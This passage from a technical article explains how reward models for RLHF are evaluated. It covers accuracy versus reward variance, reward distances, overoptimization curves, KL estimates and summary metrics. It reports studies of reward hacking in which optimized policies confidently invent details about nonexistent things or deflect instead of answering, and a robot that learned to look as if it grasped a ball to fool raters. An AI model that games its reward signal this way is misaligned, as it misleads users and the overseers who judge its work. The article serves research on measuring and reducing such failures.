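Razin and colleagues prove two further theorems about accuracy for a simplified "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every response to every prompt. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to improve the gold score, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which training improves it quickly. The accurate model gives all the likely responses similar scores, while the inaccurate one scores a single good response far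 above the others and ranks the rest in reverse order. A more general version covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so the result doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

The other theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy. For example, two responses to a prompt may be equally good, but one reward model gives a high score only to the first and the other only to the second. A policy that often generates the first response but almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often generates the second response but almost never the first, so no single ranking of the reward models can be right for both policies.

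To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, using ArmoRM as the gold signal. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from Pythia and UltraFeedback. A sixth ranked all responses as ArmoRM did but scored them closer together. They put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring the variance.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
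|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Pythia responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% Pythia responses | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% Pythia responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% Pythia responses | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No Pythia responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold signal | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate reward model with low variance improved the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one proxy improved the gold score faster than training on the gold signal itself. With longer training, the gold scores of policies trained on proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

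After one epoch, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold score. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures cover only a handful of reward models, and one was built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, which helps explain the negative correlations. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship changes with the choice of reward models.

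In another experiment with four public reward models and several Pythia and Llama policies, the best reward model varied from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best gold score. High variance helps a policy learn faster to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, even when those scores are inaccurate.

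Multiplying the scores by a constant doesn't solve the problem of low variance. Doubling them quadruples the variance but also amplifies the noise in gradient estimates, and in preliminary experiments rescaling did not change the trends. Best-of-n sampling avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model can outperform a perfectly accurate one under this method.

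### Errors that help

Shang and colleagues found that a wrong ranking can speed up learning. Suppose a mediocre response is common and an excellent one is rare. Policy-gradient training tends to settle on the mediocre response first, because it reinforces a response more strongly when the response is more probable, as well as when it scores higher. By the time the policy writes little else, the excellent response has become even rarer and progress nearly stops. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score prevents this slowdown.

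A policy can stall on a mediocre response before learning an excellent one, and the delay can provably be arbitrarily long if the excellent response starts out rare enough. In a small simulation, the excellent response earns 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. A policy trained on these correct rewards stalls on the mediocre response. If the mediocre response is incorrectly given −1 instead, the policy goes straight to the excellent one. Conversely, a bad response with a middling proxy score can slow a policy's improvement even if it never becomes the policy's most likely response.

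Other errors make almost no difference. A response that scores below the policy's average will usually lose probability whether its score is slightly or badly wrong. Errors on very improbable responses also have little effect on policy-gradient training at first, whereas in best-of-n a bad response needs to appear only once among the candidates. But the theorem guarantees safety only below a probability that shrinks exponentially with training time, so it gives little assurance about errors on one-in-a-thousand responses in a long run.

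These results suggest a correction to accuracy. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy doesn't count a misordered pair as an error if the worse response scores below the policy's average proxy score. Computing it requires sampling from the policy, which takes little compute compared with training. With the 13 public reward models, it usually predicted gains in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model by it usually sacrificed less gold score. Still, its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to pairs of responses that the policy is likely to write didn't consistently help.

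### Do distances between reward functions avoid these problems?

Researchers in robotics and game-playing looked for an alternative to accuracy before RLHF became common. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares two reward functions without training a policy on either.

EPIC first removes differences that cannot affect the best policy. In a game with many moves, a designer can add a bonus for reaching a promising position and subtract it again when the player leaves, a trick known as potential shaping. The total changes only by an amount that depends on the starting position, so the best strategy stays the same. EPIC cancels such bonuses by subtracting suitable averages. It then correlates the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of situations, the coverage distribution,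 and converts the correlation ρ into a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Identical rewards have a distance of 0 and exactly opposite ones a distance of 1. Gleave and colleagues prove that

policy regret ≤ 16 K × (size of the gold reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − d)

where d, which is less than 1, is the factor by which rewards lose value with each step of delay. K has much the same role as in the earlier inequality. It must be large enough that neither reward's optimal policy visits any situation more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does.

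For language models, K can be so large that the guarantee is almost useless. Without a KL penalty, an optimal policy can put all its probability on one response to each prompt. If that response has a probability of one in a billion under the coverage distribution, K is at least a billion. The average, like accuracy, also hides rare errors at the top of the reward scale.

For a reward model that scores a whole response once, the natural counterpart of removing shaping is to subtract each prompt's average score. The EPIC distance then depends only on the ordinary correlation between the model's scores and the gold scores. Under the independent-noise model, this correlation carries the same information as accuracy, and 80% accuracy corresponds to a distance of 0.31. EPIC also ignores scale, so dividing every gold score by 100 gives a reward at distance zero from the original. EPIC's guarantee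 covers the policies that training would eventually reach, but not how long training takes to reach them. Shang and colleagues criticize reward distances in general for this omission, because two rewards can rank all policies in the same order and still differ greatly in how fast a policy learns from them.

When rewards are given for individual steps, EPIC also averages over transitions between situations that could never follow one another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this tests a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. Text generation is an extreme case, because adding a token to a text can produce only that text plus the token, so almost every randomly chosen transition is impossible.

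*STARC* (2023) generalizes the approach to a family of distances, which combine different ways of removing harmless differences with different ways of measuring size and distance. Wen and colleagues note that it also has regret bounds for optimal policies, and that work of this kind assumes access to the gold reward function. In RLHF, that function is in people's heads. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that learned rewards can rarely be compared with the true reward outside benchmarks. They suggest training a substitute for the true reward on a large human dataset, or comparing many learned rewards with one another and trusting the largest cluster. But the largest cluster could be misleading if its reward models all learned the same bias, such as favouring long answers.

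*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), which requires neither a gold reward nor training a policy on the reward model. The method generates a series of policies, each guaranteed to be better than the last, and measures how well the reward model's preferences among them match that order. Wang and colleagues report that PPAC outperforms existing metrics on gridworlds (simple games on a grid of squares) and continuous control tasks such as steering a simulated body. They did not test it on language models, where it would need a series of policies, each of which people are known to prefer to the last.

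## How is a reward model stress-tested against a gold signal?

In a stress test, researchers optimize against a reward model harder and harder and check at each stage whether the responses are still improving by a standard they trust. Accuracy and reward distances, by contrast, judge the model without optimizing against it. Most later stress tests follow the procedure Gao and colleagues established.

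1. Choose a gold signal.
2. Obtain a proxy, either by training one on pairs that the gold signal has labeled or by taking a finished reward model.
3. Increase the optimization pressure. For best-of-n sampling this means a larger n, and for reinforcement learning it means more training steps.
4. At each level of pressure, score the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold signal, and average over many prompts.
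5. Plot both averages against the KL distance from the starting policy.

The result is an overoptimization curve, which shows how much pressure the reward model withstands before overoptimization sets in.

Averaging across prompts is necessary because results on single prompts are erratic. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a small proxy picked answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

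| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

### The original experiment

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold signal. They scored 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy with it and labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by PPO without a KL penalty.

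To make the reward models comparable, each model's scores were shifted so that the starting policy's average score was 0. The gold scores were divided by their standard deviation, and each proxy's scores were rescaled to match the gold model's confidence as closely as possible.

Two simple formulas fitted the gold scores. With d = √KL, the gain over the starting policy is

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

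reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are positive numbers fitted to each curve. A result by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, helps to explain the square root. If the starting policy's gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats can raise the average by more than σ√(2K). Plotted against d, this limit is a straight line.

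In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope and β measures how quickly the gains from further optimization shrink. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score to independent noise, and β mostly to errors that grow as the selected responses become less like the proxy's training data.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. (One of the paper's captions mislabels α/(2β) as the maximum score.) With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at one standard deviation at 4 nats, or about n = 148. Halving β doubles the peak gain but moves the peak to 16 nats, which would take about 24 million draws per prompt.

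The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where α is the gain at a distance of one nat, because log d is zero there. The curve's slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds near the starting point.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and it predicted the new gold scores well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

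### Larger proxies and more data

Larger proxies withstood more optimization. With the training data held constant, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, α and β both varied roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, only β had to vary with proxy size, because a single value of α fitted all sizes.

Policy size had less effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization against the same proxy than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

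Above about 2,000 comparisons, more training data also raised the gold score, though α and β followed no clear trend. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same examples didn't help. The validation loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 and 0.693 for guessing.

Aouad and colleagues looked for such a trend in the height of the peak. Their gold signal was a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold gain at any n. For M training comparisons, it closely followed

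peak gain = a + b√(log M)

For the smallest proxy, a formula with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. A formula with log M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. Both fit far better than a straight line in M, which explained 57.1%. Returns to data therefore diminish steeply. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only a quarter.

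Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. Their smallest training set covered two prompts and their largest covered 1,000, so the improvement may come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons.

### The KL distance under best-of-n sampling

For best-of-n, most researchers calculate the distance from n alone, with the formula used in the boiling-point example:

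KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation of this formula assumes that no two responses have the same score and that the policy rarely writes the same response twice. A response that outscores a share u of the starting policy's responses wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so best-of-n makes it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable. The KL distance is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses. The average of log u over those responses is −1/n, which gives the formula.

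*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the distance. Suppose a policy has two possible answers, equally likely, and the reward model prefers one. At n = 8 the formula gives 1.20 nats, but the true distance is 0.67. The distance cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n, because the policy can do no more than always give the preferred answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the same kind of ceiling in an exact calculation with a small set of outputs.

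If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula is therefore nearly exact when n²δ is much smaller than 1, which is usually true for long answers. For a question such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was clearly too high even when n was about 20.

The distances in the boiling-point example also depend on the assumption that each kind of response comes in many wordings with slightly different scores. If each kind were a single fixed text, the distance at n = 500 would be 4.5 nats instead of 5.2.

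Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate, which uses the starting policy's probability ε of the selected response. Let q = (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance that n draws all miss that response. The estimate is

q × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − q) × log[(1 − q)/ε]

averaged over selected responses. It is close to the usual formula when nε is small and approaches −log ε when nε is large.

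Overstating the KL distance stretches the best-of-n curve to the right but doesn't change the gold score at each n. Comparing two reward models at the same n is therefore still fair, but best-of-n looks less efficient than it is when compared with reinforcement learning at the same KL distance.

### Estimating every smaller n from one sample

Drawing a new set of responses for every n would be wasteful. Gao and colleagues used a method from *WebGPT* (2021), the paper on an OpenAI model that answers questions with the help of a web browser. Draw N responses to a prompt once and sort them from the lowest proxy score to the highest. For any n up to N, the estimated gold score is

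sum over i from n to N of [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × gold score of the i-th response

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(N, n) possible sets of n responses, and the i-th response wins in C(i − 1, n − 1) of them. The formula is thus the average result over every set of n that the sample contains, and it is unbiased.

Suppose four responses, in order of rising proxy score, have gold scores of 0, 1, 3 and 2.

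| n | Weights on the four responses | Estimated gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 |

These four responses are enough to show a rise and a fall. At n = N, however, the estimate for each prompt depends on a single response, so the curve is least certain at its right-hand end. Neighbouring points also share most of their data, so the curve looks smoother than the evidence warrants.

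### Adding label noise

Gao and colleagues' labels were perfectly consistent, while human raters often disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with openly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, and flipped 25% of the training labels at random to imitate such disagreement. Their gold signal was a 7-billion-parameter reward model of human preferences from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating RLHF. The proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion.

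They went up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many responses to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Overoptimization was still hard to see under best-of-n without label noise, so if a curve hasn't turned down, the test may just have stopped too early. With label noise, the curve can turn down much sooner. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, cite an earlier experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% label noise made best-of-n results worse beyond n = 16.

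Random flips crudely imitate human disagreement, because people disagree more often about two similar responses than about a good one and a terrible one. Aouad and colleagues instead drew noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which flips close pairs most often. This changed 33.6% of the labels, and the peak gain still followed roughly the same trend.

Coste and colleagues also trained five proxies on identical data, changing only the random seed. The one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust. The results from the five seeds suggest that proxies with slightly different losses are not always equally robust, and that a test of one proxy is weak evidence about the method that produced it.

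Reinforcement learning has no formula for KL distance like the one for best-of-n, so researchers estimate the distance from samples. Averaging the log probability ratio gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate, which can even be negative, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out. Coste and colleagues instead averaged half the squared log ratio, which Schulman (2020) describes in *Approximating KL Divergence* as a good but biased estimator.

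The bias can be large when the policy has moved far. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the true distance is at most √(2 × estimate). Coste and colleagues' PPO plots extend to an estimated distance of 150. If they applied the formula to whole responses, the true distance at that point is at most about 17 nats.

### Recent uses

Researchers now use the test mainly to compare ways of training reward models. *APLOT* (2025) compares proxies on 300 prompts outside the training distribution, with a 27-billion-parameter gold model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three proxies on 1,000 prompts with n up to 405. Of the three, the ordinary Bradley-Terry proxy gave its chosen responses the highest scores, but the gold model gave those responses the lowest scores.

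*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also measures, every 50 training steps, how often the proxy and the gold model agree on pairs of the current policy's responses. This can show whether the proxy is losing accuracy as the policy changes.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared two proxy reward models, one based on Qwen and the other on Llama, with the same held-out accuracy of 79.8%. They trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against each proxy, with three seeds per combination and a small KL penalty. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off. They then asked the policies neutral factual questions, and questions about studies, laws and towns that do not exist.

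| Policy | Proxy | Proxy gain not matched by gold | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | – | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (before training) | – | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

For the Qwen policy, the two proxies did almost equally well on the stress test but encouraged opposite faults. The Qwen proxy rewarded confidently making things up, while the Llama proxy rewarded telling users how to look up the answer instead of answering. An average gold score shows how much optimization has raised or lowered quality, but researchers have to read the responses to learn what went wrong.

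The share of unmatched gain depended more on the starting policy than on the proxy. Wang and colleagues think this is because the Llama policy was weaker and had less real quality to gain.

The KL penalty also affects the shape of the curve. In one exploratory run with a much looser penalty, the gold score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under tighter penalties. Gao and colleagues had found that a penalty worked like stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point.

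### Choosing the gold signal

A model is the most convenient gold signal because it can score millions of responses cheaply and consistently. When the gold model also labels the proxy's training data, the test measures only how accurately the proxy copies it. If the gold model favours long answers, a proxy that copies this bias perfectly will pass.

Even a gold model can be wrong. On the riddle, it scored the answer about a pothole (0.55) above the correct answer, a sponge (0.48). In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), the gold model agreed with human preferences on 75.2% of validation pairs. That may be close to the highest agreement possible, given how often people disagree with each other, but the model could still have consistent biases.

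Testing a finished reward model against an independent gold model avoids training one to copy the other, but a disagreement may then be the gold model's mistake. The two may still share blind spots if they come from the same base model or similar preference data. Selecting the responses with the highest proxy scores makes this worse, because those are the most likely to exploit a shared fault. *WebGPT* used a second reward model, trained on separate data, to predict human preferences. It worked well up to n = 64, but the researchers expected it to become too optimistic at large enough n.

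Wang and colleagues averaged two gold models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, and checked them against language models from other families. The gold models agreed with each other on 91.4% of pairs, while the outside language models agreed with the average on 85% to 87%. Both gold models belong to the Skywork series and share base families with the proxies, so their closer agreement may come partly from shared faults.

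Human votes avoid the faults specific to reward models, but they are expensive. Measuring a win rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 votes, so measuring ten points on the curve for each of ten proxies would take 250,000 votes.

Human raters also make mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on those raters' votes would score this behavior highly, and a new panel watching from the same angle would approve it too. Gao and colleagues call this gap between what raters choose and what they want the main limitation of their experiment. For tasks with a single correct answer, a program that checks the answer can avoid this gap, as in the best-of-n tests in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026).

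### What to report

Readers can interpret an overoptimization curve only if the researchers state:

- which gold signal they used, how often it agrees with people, and whether it shares a base model or training data with the proxy;
- how many comparisons the proxy learned from, who or what labeled them, and how much noise the researchers added;
- which starting policy they used, with its sampling settings, and whether the test prompts were new to the proxy;
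- the largest n and the number of responses drawn per prompt, or, for reinforcement learning, the algorithm, KL penalty and number of steps;
- how they calculated the KL distance;
- how they set the zero and unit of each score, which Wang and colleagues did by using the same reference responses for every model;
- how much the results vary across prompts and across proxies trained with different seeds;
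- which analyses they planned in advance, since a researcher who can choose the stopping point after seeing the curve can make almost any proxy look robust.

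## How can an overoptimization curve be reduced to one number?

To rank reward models by how well they withstand optimization, researchers have to reduce each overoptimization curve to a single number. That number always leaves out some information about the curve, so different ways of calculating it can rank the same reward models differently.

As an example, two invented curves show the gold gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations, as a function of x, the square root of the KL distance.

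ideal curve: f(x) = x(1 − 0.1x)

actual curve: g(x) = x(1 − 0.3x)

The ideal curve shows the gain in gold score when best-of-n sampling selects the response with the highest gold score. The actual curve shows the gain in gold score when it selects by proxy score instead. The test stops at n = 1,024, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 5.93 nats, or x = 2.436.

| Summary | Ideal curve | Actual curve |
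|---|---|---|
| Peak gain | 1.84 | 0.83 |
| KL distance at the peak | 5.9 nats (end of the test) | 2.8 nats (n = 43) |
| Gain at n = 64 | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Gain at n = 1,024 | 1.84 | 0.66 |
| Fall from peak to end | 0 | 21% |
| Average gain over the range of x | 1.02 | 0.62 |

### Peaks, end points and falls

The peak gain is the improvement a developer could get by stopping optimization at the best moment. Aouad and colleagues used it to compare amounts of training data. But a developer without a gold signal doesn't know when to stop, and the peak gain doesn't measure what happens afterwards. In the exact calculation in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, best-of-n sampling against one proxy raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.68 and then drives it down towards 0.10. The peak gain for this proxy would show the reward more than doubling but omit its later fall towards about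 a third of its starting value.

Peak gain also can't distinguish a reward model that only makes responses worse from one that scores at random. Every curve starts at zero gain, so both have a peak of zero.

The KL distance at the peak shows how much optimization is safe, but it is hard to measure because most curves are flat near the top. The actual curve above stays within 5% of its peak from about n = 14 to n = 170. The distance also doesn't measure the size of the gain. The curve x(0.1 − 0.01x) peaks at 25 nats, just as the ideal curve does, but its gain is a tenth as large.

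For a developer who has already settled on a value of n, the gain at that n is the most useful summary. At a large n it depends mainly on the few responses with the highest proxy scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examines this region by estimating how true quality varies with a response's rank in a fixed pool of candidates. Write E(u) for the average gold score of responses that outscore a share u of the others. Then

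gold score at n = ∫₀¹ E(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du

If E(u) drops only near u = 1, a small n is safe and a large one is not.

The drop in gold score from its peak to the end of the run measures overoptimization most directly, but a reward model that scores at random shows no drop because the gold score never rises. Noise can also create a false drop by inflating the peak. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the drop on a smoothed curve. In one of their runs, the gold score peaked at step 370 of 600, and the later drop was not statistically significant.

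In the same run, the capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. This is their name for the share of the proxy gain that the gold signal doesn't match:

capture index = 1 − gold gain / proxy gain

The capture index kept rising because the proxy score did. Wang and colleagues calculate it only when the proxy gain is at least 0.25 standard deviations, because the ratio is unstable for small gains. The index also depends on the units of the proxy score. Under the independent-noise model with 80% accuracy, it is 0.19 if both scores have a standard deviation of 1, but 0.35 if the proxy score is the gold score plus an error.

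### Three summaries for checkable answers

Frick and colleagues summarize the curve in three ways for tasks where a program marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). They draw 32 responses to each prompt and trace the curve from k = 1 to k = 32, where k is the number of candidates.

- The maximum achieved performance is the highest average gold score at any k.
- The end score is the average gold score at k = 32.
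- The error with respect to ground truth is the average, over all 32 values of k, of (gold score of the selected response − best gold score among the k candidates)².

When scores are either 0 or 1, the squared difference is 1 if the reward model picks a wrong answer even though a right one was available, and 0 otherwise. The error is therefore the average gap between the ideal and actual curves, so it measures the area between them.

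Suppose four responses to a problem are, in order of rising proxy score, wrong, right, right and wrong.

| k | Chance that the selected answer is right | Chance that a right answer is available | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 83% | 33% |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The maximum is 0.50, which is no better than picking at random. Only the end score of 0 and the squared error of 0.52 show that this reward model does harm.

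The squared error gives every k equal weight, so half the weight falls on k = 17 to 32, which covers only 13% of the range in √KL. An area measured along √KL gives much more weight to small k.

All three summaries describe mild optimization, because k = 32 is only 2.5 nats, though many reward models were already overoptimized within that range on a coding benchmark. They also mostly describe prompts of medium difficulty, because Frick and colleagues generally dropped prompts that the policy answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time.

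### The degree of overoptimization, γ

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, proposed an area measure for longer curves. They calculate it as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 responses from the policy to each of 500 mathematics problems.
2. For each n, select the response with the highest proxy score and average the gold scores of the selected responses over the problems.
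3. Fit the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues, x(α − βx), to these averages, where x = √KL. The fitted curve is g.
4. Do the same with the gold signal selecting the responses. The fitted curve is f.
5. Calculate

γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx

Here k is the end of the tested range. The formula in step 3 is zero at x = 0, so the starting policy's average score has to be subtracted first.

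Kim and colleagues call f the curve for the gold reward model and g the curve for the proxy. Their appendix shows that g plots the gold score of the response the proxy selects, not the proxy's own score. They also define k, the upper limit of the integral, as the largest KL distance, 5.93, but their horizontal axis is the square root of KL distance. The limit should therefore be 2.436, where the data end. Integrating to 5.93 would extend the fitted curves to 35 nats, which would take more than 10¹⁵ draws per prompt.

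For the two invented curves, the area between them is

0.2 × 2.436³ / 3 = 0.96

and the area under the ideal curve is 2.48, so γ = 0.39. Dividing by the area under the actual curve, 1.52, would give 0.63. Integrating to 5.93 would give 1.31.

If the actual curve never rises above the ideal one, γ is 1 minus the ratio of the actual curve's area to the ideal curve's. It then measures the share of the achievable gain that is lost over the whole range of optimization, while the NDR measures the share that is kept at one level. The gold signal has a γ of 0 and a random scorer has 1. A value above 1 means selection by the proxy made the responses worse on average.

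Despite its name, γ can be high without any overoptimization. Under the independent-noise model, the gold score never falls and the NDR equals the correlation ρ at every n. This makes γ equal to 1 − ρ, which is 0.19 at 80% accuracy. γ therefore doesn't distinguish a reward model that selects weakly from one that selects well and then fails.

### Published values of γ

Kim and colleagues measured γ for 14 public reward models with two policies. Their two gold signals were an exact check of the final answer and a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution. The table gives some of the values for the exact check.

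| Reward model | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B policy | Llama-3-8B-Instruct policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.416 | 0.435 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.457 | 0.349 |
| internlm2-7b-reward | 0.598 | 0.540 |
| GRM-llama3-8B | 0.736 | 0.772 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 0.757 | 0.623 |
| Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 0.994 | 1.018 |

The Oasst model was no better than a random choice. GRM-llama3-8B did better than Math-Shepherd with one policy and clearly worse with the other. A γ measured on one policy may therefore not hold for another.

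Skywork-o1-Open-PRM was the gold model in the other set of measurements, yet it lost more than 40% of the achievable gain. With the Llama policy, it did worse than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. When the Skywork model is the gold signal, γ counts every disagreement between the two as an error by the Qwen model.

The Llama results also show an unexplained pattern. For 12 of the 13 other reward models, γ with the Skywork gold model is 0.567 times γ with the exact check, to within rounding. Two separate measurements would be very unlikely to differ by the same factor for so many models, so the two sets of Llama results shouldn't count as independent evidence.

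### Different curves with the same γ

All three of these curves have a γ of 0.39 when compared with the same ideal curve up to n = 1,024.

| Actual curve | Peak gain | n at the peak | Gain at n = 64 | Gain at n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual fall: x(1 − 0.3x) | 0.83 | 43 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| No fall: 0.513x | 1.25 | 1,024 | 0.91 | 1.25 |
| Collapse: equal to the ideal curve up to n = 87, then zero | 1.52 | 87 | 1.46 | 0 |

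A developer who plans to draw 64 responses should choose the reward model that collapses. At n = 1,024, using that model would waste all the computing, and the reward model that never falls would be best. Reporting γ with the gain at one or two fixed values of n would show this difference.

### What γ depends on

The largest n matters a great deal. For the invented curve x(1 − 0.3x), stopping the test at different points gives:

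| Largest n | γ | Fall from peak to end |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 64 | 0.27 | 0.5% |
| 1,024 | 0.39 | 21% |
| 60,000 | 0.53 | 81% |

Values of γ are therefore comparable only between tests that stop at the same n.

The fitted formula also affects the result, because it allows only one smooth hump and can't represent a sudden collapse. Fitting it by least squares to the collapsing curve above, with points evenly spaced in x, gives roughly x(1.79 − 0.77x). This moves the peak from n = 87 to about n = 9 and raises γ from 0.39 to 0.50. At small n, the fitted curve rises above the ideal one, which is impossible for the true averages. The absolute value in γ's definition counts this excess as a loss, which accounts for part of the increase. Calculating the area from the measured points avoids the problem. Kim and colleagues show two examples in which the formula fits well, but the fit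 still needs checking when a curve has an unusual shape.

Rescaling the proxy scores doesn't affect γ, because best-of-n sampling uses only their order. Multiplying all gold scores by a constant doesn't affect γ either, because it changes both areas by the same factor, but it does change the peak and end gains. Stretching the gold scale unevenly changes all of these summaries. For instance, if a gold model gives excellent responses extremely high scores, a few prompts with such responses can dominate the average.

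### How uncertain is the number?

If 40% of the answers selected at n = 1,024 are correct, 500 problems give a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The uncertainty in γ or in a peak has no such simple formula, but resampling the prompts gives an estimate:

1. Draw 500 prompts at random from the original 500, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Average the curves for those prompts, refit the formula if the summary uses one, and recalculate the summary.
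3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling has to keep all of a prompt's responses together, because responses to the same prompt tend to be similarly good or bad. Treating them as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow. Two reward models can be compared by using the same resampled prompts for both and calculating the interval for the difference between them. This removes most of the variation due to some prompts being harder than others.

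Resampling prompts doesn't correct the upward bias of a peak, because taking the highest point in each resample again favors points that are high by chance. It is safer to choose n on half the prompts and measure the gain at that n on the other half. Resampling prompts also doesn't show how much the result would change if the proxy were retrained. Wang and colleagues also resample over seeds when they have several.

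### The cost of γ

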